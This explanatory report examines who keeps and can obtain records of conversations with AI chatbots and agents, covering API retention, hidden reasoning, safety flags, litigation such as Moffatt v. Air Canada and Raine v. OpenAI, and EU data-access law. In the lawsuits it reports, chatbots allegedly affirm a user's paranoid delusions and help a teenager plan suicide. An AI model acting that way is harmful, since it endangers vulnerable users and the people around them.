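# Who should hold and access transcripts of conversations between people and AI agents

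## What is in a transcript, and who has a copy of it?

A transcript is the series of messages that a person and an AI system exchanged, as the person saw them. When people disagree about what the system said or did, the transcript is usually the best evidence. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT produce transcripts, and so do AI agents, which are language models that can also use tools to search files, send mail or fill in forms. The full record includes the transcript and what the person did not see: hidden instructions, the model's version, retrieved memories, calls to other software, safety flags and timestamps.

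Two kinds of organisation usually handle these records. The AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs the model. The deployer, such as an insurer or an employer, provides an agent for its customers or staff to use. For a person using ChatGPT at home, OpenAI fills both roles. When an insurer rents a model for its customer-service agent, the insurer is the deployer and a separate AI company runs the model, so copies of the conversation are spread across both companies.

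### The storm claim

In an invented example, a storm damages a customer's roof, and the customer opens a chat with the agent on their insurer's website. The chat has eight messages. The customer reports the damage, the agent asks for the date and policy number, the customer gives both, and the agent confirms that the policy covers storms. In the fifth message, the customer asks how long they have to file a claim. The agent answers 60 days in the sixth, although the policy allows 30. The customer then writes that they will wait for a roofer's estimate and asks for confirmation in writing. In the eighth message, the agent replies that it has sent an e-mail. The customer files on day 45, and the insurer rejects the claim as late.

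### Why the model itself has no copy

A language model takes in text, computes a reply and retains nothing of the conversation, which engineers call statelessness. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *We need to talk about chatbot privacy* that any memory users notice comes from the application around the model.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes how developers' software communicates with Claude through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. With each new question, the developer's application sends the whole conversation so far, then adds Claude's reply to the history. In the storm claim, the four requests contain one, three, five and seven messages, so the application sends the customer's opening message four times.

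AI companies offer storage as an extra. Anthropic is testing a feature that holds a conversation between requests, but it deletes the conversation within an hour of its last use. OpenAI's *Conversation state* states that OpenAI saves each response for 30 days unless the developer switches this off, and that developers can also create a stored conversation, with messages, tool calls and tool outputs, to which the 30-day limit does not apply.

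Because the model is stateless, each request includes the earlier replies, but these need not have come from the model. Anthropic lets developers write them, and developers have ordinary reasons to do so, such as giving the model a sample answer to imitate. As evidence, the AI company's copy is therefore limited to what the insurer's software sent and what the model returned. It doesn't show what appeared on the customer's screen, because the insurer's software could have shortened or replaced the sixth message before displaying it.

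Someone who held all four requests could partly check the history by comparing the sixth message as the model produced it with the version the insurer's software sent back in the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar automatic check on some newer models. The API returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages that preceded a piece of the model's hidden reasoning have changed. Anthropic built this to stop rivals from copying its models, and a developer can avoid the error by dropping the reasoning from the request. The absence of an error is therefore only weak evidence that the history is unaltered, and it is no evidence of what appeared on the screen.

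### The layers of the full record

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares five consumer chatbots and defines the data they generate broadly, to include prompts and outputs, uploaded files, voice, technical details such as timestamps and device identifiers, stored memories, and safety signals. An agent's data also includes tool calls. The table applies these categories to the storm claim.

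| Layer | In the storm claim | Does the customer normally see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible messages | The eight messages and any photographs of the roof | Yes |
| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) | Rules on tone, on topics and on when to pass a customer to a human | No |
| Model version and settings | Which model answered, and how much reasoning the insurer's settings allowed | Rarely |
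| Retrieved memories and documents | A note about an earlier claim; the policy clause on deadlines | Rarely |
| Hidden reasoning | Text that the model generated before it answered | At most a summary |
| Tool calls and results | The policy search, the command to send mail, the mail service's response | Sometimes, in part |
| Safety flags | An automatic classifier's scores for each message | No |
| Timestamps | When each message and each tool call occurred | Sometimes, for messages |

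The hidden layers of the transcript matter because the same answer on the customer's screen can have different causes. Suppose the sixth message did promise 60 days. The policy search may have returned an outdated document with a 60-day limit, in which case the fault lies in the insurer's files. The model may have written 60 even though the search returned the correct clause, or an employee may have typed the wrong figure into the system prompt.

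Some layers exist only if somebody records them. The sample replies in Anthropic's documentation include an identifier, the model's name, the reason the reply ended and a count of the text processed, but no time of day, so an insurer that wants reliable times should have its own software log them. Retrieved memories are also easy to overlook. Zweifel-Keegan describes how applications convert past exchanges into numerical codes, search those codes for matches to each new prompt, and insert the matches into the conversation where the user can't see them. The developer determines whether a log of that step survives. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that privacy rules written only for "inputs" and "outputs" may miss some of the risks.

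Hidden reasoning is the hardest layer to obtain. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting gives developers the raw text. They can request a summary written by a different model, and newer models return no readable reasoning unless they request it. Developers also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which their software sends back with later requests. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the same policy of withholding the raw text and supplying summaries on request. The insurer's database may therefore contain the reasoning behind the figure of 60, encrypted so that nobody at the insurer can read it.

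Safety flags also stay inside company systems, though they can become important evidence. Tech Policy Press reports on a lawsuit against OpenAI over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with confidence above 50%.

### When the agent acts

An agent's record includes its actions as well as the conversation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent handles a user's message. The agent's software gathers the chat history, relevant memories and descriptions of the available tools, and passes them to the model as a list of messages. If the model's output is a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. This loop repeats until the task is complete or the software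 reaches a fixed number of steps. The software returns a reply to the user only after the loop ends. How much of the list the user can see depends on the channel and the settings.

In the storm claim, the loop runs at least twice. After the fifth message, the model generates a request for a policy search, the software adds the result to the list, and the model writes the sixth message. After the seventh, the model sends the mail tool a command with an address, a subject line and a text. The mail service returns a success or failure notice, and the model writes that it has sent the e-mail. That message is only an assertion, and the evidence for it is the tool call and the mail service's response. If the service reported a failure, the transcript alone would mislead anyone who relied on it. If the agent had also filed a claim form, the record would need to include the form as submitted.

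Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, recommend logs that capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They recommend that the agent's developer build these logs and that the deployer configure and protect them. They also want users to have an interface for inspecting what an agent did on their behalf. An insurer that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI could log the tool calls and outcomes in full, but at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

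### Where the copies arise

The customer's copy is what the screen showed, without any of the hidden layers. It may vanish when the browser closes, unless the customer takes screenshots or the website keeps a history. The confirmation e-mail, if it arrived, is a second, more durable piece of evidence, provided it repeats the 60-day figure. Some products also let users download their conversations. OpenAI offers a file for its university workspaces that can include the conversations, their attachments, and account and conversation metadata.

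The insurer is in the best position to hold a nearly complete record, since its software assembles the prompts, runs the tools and displays the replies. It lacks the readable reasoning and any safety scores that the AI company computed and did not share. The insurer may also have kept very little. Many deployers reach models through a cloud host, a company that rents out computing, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that full logging of requests and responses is "disabled by default". The deployer has to switch it on and supply the storage, and some newer ways of calling a model bypass this logging. An insurer can write its own logs instead, but it has to set them up before the dispute.

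If the insurer sends its requests directly to the AI company, that company also has a copy. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the data to prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. The customer in the storm claim filed on day 45, so OpenAI's copy would have expired before anyone knew there was a dispute, unless an exception applied or the insurer had chosen a longer-lasting form of storage.

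The AI company may never have had a lasting copy, because business customers can apply for zero data retention, under which it does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a new version in which automated systems look for misuse across related conversations while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. In the storm claim, the customer is the insurer, because it buys the service. OpenAI would see only the category and severity of an alert, and the insurer could hold the only copy of the chat kept by a company.

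When a model runs through a cloud host, the host may also keep a copy of the transcript. According to AWS's *Data retention*, what AWS keeps depends on the model and the deployer's settings. It retains nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5.2, it keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days by default and may have its own staff review them, but does not share them with Anthropic. A customer who writes to Anthropic about a chat that ran through AWS may therefore be writing to a company that never received it. Outside tools also hold parts of the record. The mail service in the storm claim, for example, has a copy of the e-mail and sets its own rules on how long to keep it.

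### Custody, access and deletion

Custody means holding a record, with the practical power to keep, delete or alter it. Access means being able to read or copy the record, whoever has custody. The insurer has custody of the encrypted reasoning without access to it. OpenAI is developing a storage option that would put it in a similar position, because it would keep the content on its own servers while the business customer held the decryption keys. According to AWS's documentation, when one storage setting is turned off, AWS may still retain data from some models for safety review, but the developer can no longer retrieve it. The insurer's customers usually have access without custody, since they can read an old chat on the insurer's website only until the insurer takes the page down. A legal right to a copy also gives access, without changing who has custody of the original.

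Whoever holds a copy of a transcript can generally delete that copy but not the others. When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from the user's own history, and the company may erase other copies in response, but it need not erase them all. Christakis found that chats read by human reviewers can remain on file for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for up to seven. Similarly, if the insurer erased its logs, the customer would still have the e-mail.

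### Reasons to keep a record and reasons not to

The customer whose storm claim was rejected wants a complete and lasting record of the conversation, and so does an honest insurer when a customer misremembers what the agent wrote. But nobody knows in advance which conversations will end in a dispute, so a rule that preserves this customer's conversation also preserves everyone else's. Christakis notes that people confide health symptoms, legal strategies and moments of acute distress to chatbots.

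Safety monitoring is another reason to retain data. OpenAI argues that some serious misuse becomes visible only across several interactions, each of which looks harmless alone. Its automated system is meant to detect such patterns without letting staff read the content, and Anthropic is introducing an option that lets organisations keep monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. Both designs ease the conflict between safety and privacy, but they do little to help prove what was said, because an AI company that sees only an alert cannot confirm what the agent told the customer about deadlines.

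Storage is part of the cost of keeping transcripts, though the text of eight messages takes up almost no space. Long agent sessions with images and tool results take up more, and any log needs protection for as long as it exists. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Google that logs become targets for attackers, since they may contain users' words and the details of each tool call. A signed receipt, a short digital proof that the customer could keep, would establish the wording of the sixth message without a large central store and so avoid some of that burden.

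## What happens in a dispute when one side controls the transcript?

In most civil disputes, the person who brings a claim has to prove it. When the claim is about what an AI system wrote, the best proof is often on the other side's servers. Three cases show how much this matters, because the plaintiffs started with different amounts of the record. A Canadian air passenger had a screenshot of one reply. The parents of an American teenager had their son's chats. The estate of a woman whose son killed her had only the excerpts he had posted online.

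### A screenshot: Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. However, the reply linked to a page about bereavement travel where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the discount on 17 November.

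Moffatt had saved a screenshot of the chatbot's reply and sent it to the airline in February 2023. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the two sides did not settle. Moffatt then claimed $880, without a lawyer, at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on documents, without an oral hearing.

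Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and that its tariff, the airline's standard contract terms, protected it. It also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted flights would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

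The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and resulting loss. The screenshot proved what the statement was. Rivers found the duty of care in the relationship between a company and its customer, and he inferred reliance from the way Moffatt had asked about the discount and pursued the refund. Nobody disputed that the screenshot was genuine, so the case doesn't show how a tribunal would treat a screenshot that the company called fake. The decision doesn't mention any chat log from Air Canada, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it ran.

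Moffatt might have won without the screenshot. Rivers accepted Moffatt's account of a phone call about the price of the discounted fare, and the decision cites no recording or notes of that call. But Moffatt's memory of the chat would have been harder to believe on its own, because the airline's published policy contradicted it, and an airline employee would have had less reason to admit the error before the case began.

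### The whole conversation: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents already had his chats when they filed the lawsuit described earlier, suing OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide at 16. The two sides therefore have little need to argue about what ChatGPT wrote, but they disagree about which parts of it matter.

The parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam and that ChatGPT itself mentioned suicide 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The parents say he first used the chatbot for homework, then began confiding in it, and that it eventually helped him plan his death.

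In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI gave a different count from the same chats. It wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that a "full reading of his chat history" showed the chatbot had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also cited messages in which Adam described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the original complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context.

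Both counts can be correct. The parents counted mentions of suicide, and OpenAI counted the times the chatbot pointed towards help. A reply that mentions suicide and urges the user to call a crisis line can count towards both totals. Neither total shows the order of events, so someone assessing the chats would want the date of each referral, the message that prompted it and what ChatGPT wrote next. The significance of a referral depends on whether the chatbot then declined to continue or carried on with the conversation.

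The messages about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts can also support either side. OpenAI treats them as evidence that the causes of his death predate ChatGPT. His parents can answer that in those same messages Adam told the company's product how vulnerable he was. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes a similar passage, in which OpenAI notes that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. A reader could take that as evidence that others missed the danger, or that ChatGPT had been told nobody else was helping him.

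The transcript let the parents contest OpenAI's reading with quotations of their own. But OpenAI also holds the rest of the record, which bears on what the company knew and how it had set up the model.

The public has had less access to the transcripts than either side. OpenAI cited a limited amount of sensitive material in its answer and filed the transcripts under seal, so only the court and the parties could read them. In an update on 17 December 2025, the company wrote that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest. Sealing protects intimate details about a dead teenager, but while it lasts, outsiders have only the two sides' excerpts to judge from.

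### Fragments: the Adams and Soelberg suits

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her. Adams had never used the chatbot. The conversations were on her son's account, and the estate began its case with what he had made public.

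Soelberg's YouTube profile had several hours of video of him scrolling through his chats with the chatbot. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that in the videos the chatbot tells him he isn't mentally ill and agrees that people are conspiring against him. The public chats contain no specific conversation about Soelberg killing himself or his mother. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI declined to give the estate the full chat history.

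Soelberg selected these fragments himself, and he believed what the chatbot was telling him. He had much more reason to film replies that confirmed his beliefs than replies that questioned them, so the videos are strong evidence that ChatGPT wrote certain things but weak evidence of how it usually behaved. The estate claims that the chatbot never suggested he speak to a mental health professional, which only the full chat history could prove. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case rests on such referrals, and the estate had no way to know whether Soelberg's chats contained any. The missing messages could also contain something far worse than the videos do.

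Collins and colleagues quote a public statement in which OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking", promised to review the filings and described its work on recognising distress. As they report it, OpenAI did not address the merits or give a reason for withholding the chats.

There appears to be no public report that OpenAI has handed over the full history since then. Part of the delay is procedural. In February 2026 a judge joined the Adams and Raine cases with ten others in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI had supported this step, and the Raine family and Adams's executor, First County Bank, had opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned. During the pause, the two sides still had to negotiate in good faith over outstanding requests for evidence, but neither could ask the court to force the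 other to comply. The pause had ended by August, when *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the cases and had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026.

Soelberg's estate has a separate case in federal court, which offers a second way to obtain the same chats. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because of the Adams case, but he refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Whether a user's heirs can demand chats without suing is a separate question.

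A court can move much faster when it sees an emergency. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), an urgent request for a temporary order, she asked the court to make OpenAI preserve and produce his complete chat logs and account activity. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Judge Harold Kahn gave the company until 17 April, eight days after she sued, to supply the chat logs to her lawyers. Like Adams, she was not the user, but OpenAI's custody of the chats didn't prevent access because a judge was willing to order it at once.

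### Who has to prove what

In a civil case, the claimant must ordinarily show that their account is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities. A judge who can't tell which side is right must find against the claimant, so the rule favours a defendant who holds the only copy of the transcript. But a defendant who raises a defence usually has to prove it. Air Canada relied on its tariff but described the terms without supplying them, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. In the storm claim, the customer would have to prove that the agent promised 60 days, and an insurer that relied on the 30-day limit would have to produce the policy.

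Courts can also draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that a party left out relevant evidence because it would have hurt their case. Rivers drew one in Moffatt, though it concerned the fare, not the chat. Moffatt had testified that an airline employee quoted a discounted fare of about $380 each way. Air Canada made only a general denial and offered no other figure, though it was best placed to know its own prices. Rivers inferred that the airline had no better evidence and used $380 to calculate the damages.

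The same reasoning could apply to an insurer that holds a log of the storm chat and refuses to show it. An adjudicator may draw the inference but doesn't have to, and a sufficient explanation for not producing the log defeats it. "We deleted all chats after 30 days, long before this customer complained" may well be sufficient. The customer also has to offer some evidence for the inference to support, such as their own testimony about the promise.

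### When electronic evidence has disappeared

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers lost electronic evidence. It applies only if a party should have preserved information for a current or expected lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and as a result lost information that nobody can restore or replace. The consequences then depend on the harm to the other side and on the party's intent.

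If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge might let the customer tell the jury that the insurer lost the chat, or stop the insurer from arguing about the chat's wording. The judge may impose the most severe sanctions only after finding that the party that lost the evidence intended to deprive the other side of it. These sanctions are presuming that the lost information was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, dismissing the case, or entering judgment against that party.

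Even serious carelessness is not enough for those sanctions. Before the current version of the rule took effect in 2015, some federal courts allowed juries to presume that information lost through negligence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. The committee that drafted the rule rejected this approach in its official notes. It reasoned that the information may have favoured either side, so the presumption could tip a trial in a way the missing evidence would not have. A claimant who never saw the log must therefore prove both that it mattered and that someone meant to destroy it, although the reasons for a deletion are usually known only inside the company that carried it out.

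In the storm claim, the insurer's duty to preserve the chat would begin once it could expect a lawsuit, perhaps when the customer disputed the rejection. If an automatic process erased the chat after that and nobody had thought to stop it, the customer could ask for measures to cure the harm. If a manager erased it after reading the complaint, the customer could ask for a presumption that the chat contained the promise. A screenshot would complicate that request because it replaces the lost wording, but the insurer could still face sanctions for losing the records of the policy search and the mail command.

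Rule 37(e) would be of little use to the Adams estate, which accuses OpenAI of withholding the chats, not losing them. Judges deal with withholding by ordering disclosure and punishing disobedience. The estate also sued in a California state court, where the federal rule does not apply. California's rules generally protect a party from sanctions when the routine, good-faith operation of its computer systems destroys data, but they let a jury consider deliberate suppression. The Soelberg estate's case is in federal court, where Rule 37(e) applies, so the loss of the same chat history could have different consequences in the two lawsuits.

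### The European Union's new presumption

The EU has gone further for some kinds of harm with Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. The date may cause disputes over software that changes constantly, because the new directive's preamble treats a substantial modification through an update as a new release. A chatbot that launched years ago could therefore come under the new rules after a big enough update.

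The directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. This settles a question still open in the California cases. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under Article 9, which covers access to evidence, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets and other people's interests. Soelberg's videos, for example, could make a claim plausible without proving it. A claimant with no screenshot or other trace of the conversation might fail at this first step, although testimony could help.

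Under Article 10, the claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant does not have to show that the defendant intended to hide anything, which is the main difference from the severe sanctions in Rule 37(e). However, the claimant still has to show that the defect caused the damage, unless another presumption applies, and the defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

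The court also presumes a causal link when the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. Another presumption helps claimants who, even after disclosure, face excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. They must still show that what they cannot fully prove is likely, and the court then presumes it. The table compares how these rules and the federal ones treat a missing log.

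| What happened to the company's log | US federal court | EU court under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company has it and refuses to disclose it | The judge can order disclosure and punish disobedience | After a plausible claim and a disclosure order, the court presumes a defect |
| The company lost it carelessly when it should have expected a lawsuit | Measures to cure the harm to the other side | No express answer; the claimant may be able to argue excessive difficulty |
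| The company destroyed it to keep it from the claimant | The judge may presume that it was unfavourable or decide the case on that basis | No express answer; national evidence rules may help |
| The company deleted it on schedule before anyone expected a dispute | No sanction | The claimant may be able to argue excessive difficulty |
| The company never made one | No sanction | A presumed defect if safety law required the product to log and the rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage |

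The second and third rows show a weakness in the directive. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which arguably excludes a log that no longer exists. A company that deletes its logs quickly could then be better placed than one that keeps them and refuses to share them. In the last row, missing logs can instead count against the company. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that cannot log its own operation even though the law requires it to.

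A much greater limit is the type of damage the directive covers. It compensates individuals for death and injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health, for damage to private property and for the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. A European version of the Raine or Adams case could qualify, but Moffatt's overpriced tickets and the customer's late storm claim could not. Those claimants would have to rely on contract law, consumer law and ordinary national rules of evidence. Companies may also argue that a chatbot's statements are information, which the preamble distinguishes from products. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper with inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. How far that reasoning extends to software that generates its advice is unsettled.

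### Does control of the record decide who is accountable?

Control matters most when the dispute is about whether the system wrote a particular sentence and the claimant has no copy. The storm claim without an e-mail or a screenshot is such a case. So is any claim that depends on what a chatbot failed to write, because excerpts can't prove an omission. Control also matters more in small disputes. Moffatt recovered $812.02, which would not pay for many hours of a lawyer's time to obtain the airline's logs. A company could win most disputes of that size because few customers would pursue them. In larger cases, custody mainly lets the holder delay disclosure, and a court can end the delay, as Judge Kahn did. Courts can also order disclosure on a much larger scale. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that a federal judge told OpenAI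 to give newspapers 20 million anonymised chats.

The claim fails as a general rule, and the Raine case is the clearest counterexample. Both sides have the chats, yet the coordinated cases were still undecided when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December 2026, more than fifteen months after the parents sued. A transcript can establish what Adam read but not causation, which depends on what he would have done if he had read something else. Evidence about that will have to come partly from outside the chats, such as from his medical history, his family and expert witnesses.

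The Adams and Soelberg estates rely on the same conversations, but Judge Seeborg noted in his ruling that whether the model encouraged violence in a way that caused Adams's death may be a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The danger that OpenAI should have warned about may also differ. One estate could therefore win while the other loses on the same transcript.

Legal categories can also settle a case before anyone considers the chats. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families will lose their strict product liability claims, which don't require proof that the company was careless, but keep their negligence claims. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026)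 summarises a ruling closer to the families' view, in an earlier suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, as holding that the chatbot may count as a product. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* describes a further defence in Raine, based on OpenAI's terms of use, that Adam used ChatGPT without the required parental permission and got around its safety measures.

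When the person harmed never used the system, whether the company owed them a duty is a separate obstacle. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. If the court finds that no such duty exists, that part of the claim will fail even with a complete transcript. If a duty depends on what the company knew, the messages alone will not be enough. The claimants would also need the safety flags, their times and any record of human review, which only the company is likely to have.

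## What right do users have to their own transcripts?

In the European Union and some American states, people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, so a user may not have to sue to see an old conversation. A request costs little or nothing, which makes it most useful in small disputes like the storm claim. However, it covers only data the company still has, and an insurer's customer will find it harder to use than a ChatGPT subscriber will.

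### The European right of access

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Article 15, that person can ask a company whether it holds such data and obtain a copy. The company must also explain why it uses the data, who has received them and, where possible, how long it plans to keep them. In the storm claim, the customer could learn which AI company or cloud host received the chat.

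The company normally has one month to answer. It can take up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month. The first copy is free, and the company can charge a reasonable fee for further copies. It can also refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it has to prove that the request is one or the other.

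What the customer typed about their roof is clearly personal data. The agent's replies probably are too, because they concern the customer's policy and influence what the customer does. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were both the candidate's personal data. The comparison has limits, since an agent's general explanation of how storms damage roofs may contain nothing about the customer.

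Article 20 adds a right to portable data, which the company must supply in a structured, machine-readable file so that people can move to another service. This right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, and only to data that the person provided. European regulators treat records of a person's activity as provided by that person, but not the conclusions a company draws from them. Courts have not settled how either right applies to each layer of an agent's record, so the table gives a likely reading for the storm claim.

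| Layer | Access (Article 15) | Portability (Article 20) |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's replies | Yes, where they concern the customer | Probably not |
| System prompt, model version and settings | Usually not, unless the customer's data make no sense without them | No |
| Retrieved memories | Yes | Only facts the customer supplied |
| Hidden reasoning | Arguable where it concerns the customer | No |
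| Tool calls and results | The parts about the customer, such as the e-mail command | Mostly not |
| Safety flags | Yes, if linked to the customer | No |
| Timestamps | Yes, if linked to the customer | Probably |

A copy must not harm the rights of other people, so the insurer could remove a note about another policyholder. The GDPR's preamble extends this protection to trade secrets, and a company might claim it for its agent's hidden reasoning or its safety scores. But under the preamble, a company should not use these concerns to withhold everything. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

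Routine deletion is a bigger obstacle than secrecy, because a company can't copy a log it has already erased. If the company no longer needs the data but the person needs them for a legal claim, Article 18 lets the person ask the company to restrict their use, which means keeping the data without otherwise using them. But the customer in the storm claim would have to know to ask before the company deleted the log.

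### Asking for a copy in order to sue

In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether a person can use the right of access to prepare a lawsuit. A German patient, DW, suspected that his dentist, FT, had made mistakes in his treatment and asked for a free copy of his records. The dentist wanted him to pay for it, as German law allowed. Two courts sided with the patient. On a further appeal, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court how to interpret the GDPR. The regulation's preamble describes access as a way for people to check that a company is using their data lawfully, but DW wanted evidence of malpractice.

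The Court of Justice ruled that DW's purpose did not matter, because the relevant articles do not require people to give reasons and the preamble cannot add that condition. The Court also rejected the German charge for a first copy, reasoning that a fee deters legitimate requests as well as needless ones and that a dentist's financial interests are not enough to justify it.

The patient had also asked for the records themselves, and the Court agreed that a summary might not be enough, because a dentist who condensed the file could omit or misstate relevant data and the patient would struggle to notice. The Court held that a person must receive a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of their data, including whole documents when they are essential for checking that the data are accurate and complete.

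In the storm claim, the insurer therefore could not answer with a note that the customer had "enquired about deadlines". The 60-day figure makes sense only beside the question that prompted it, so the customer would have a strong argument for receiving all eight messages. The argument is weaker for the full results of the policy search, because the right covers personal data, not documents as such, and the Court based part of its reasoning on the sensitivity of health records.

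### How far the Digital Omnibus would let companies refuse

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the proposal would let a company reject or charge for an access request when the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than protecting their data". The Commission also wanted to lower the burden of proof for companies that call a request excessive, and to treat overly broad requests as excessive.

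DW's request had a purpose other than data protection, and so would a request from the storm claimant. Under the Commission's wording, the insurer could argue that a customer looking for evidence is abusing the right. The customer could answer that a different purpose is not an abuse in itself, but an insurer that refused would gain time while a regulator or court decided. A request for "all my chats" might also be too broad, even though a customer who can't remember the date of a conversation may have no better way to ask.

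EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests merely by claiming abuse. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the proposal weakens the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, which is also a purpose beyond narrow data protection.

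Companies face some abusive requests. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) concerns a man who signed up for the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, and demanded his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he did this systematically to claim compensation, and the man then sought at least €1,000. The Court ruled that a company can refuse even a first request if it proves that the person intended to artificially create the conditions for a GDPR compensation claim. A long series of similar requests and claims can count as evidence of that intention.

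This ruling weakens the case for the Commission's wording, because companies can already refuse requests from people who manufacture claims. The storm claimant did not manufacture a claim, since their dispute existed before they asked for the data. If the insurer wrongly refused the request, the claimant could seek compensation, but they would have to prove that the refusal had harmed them.

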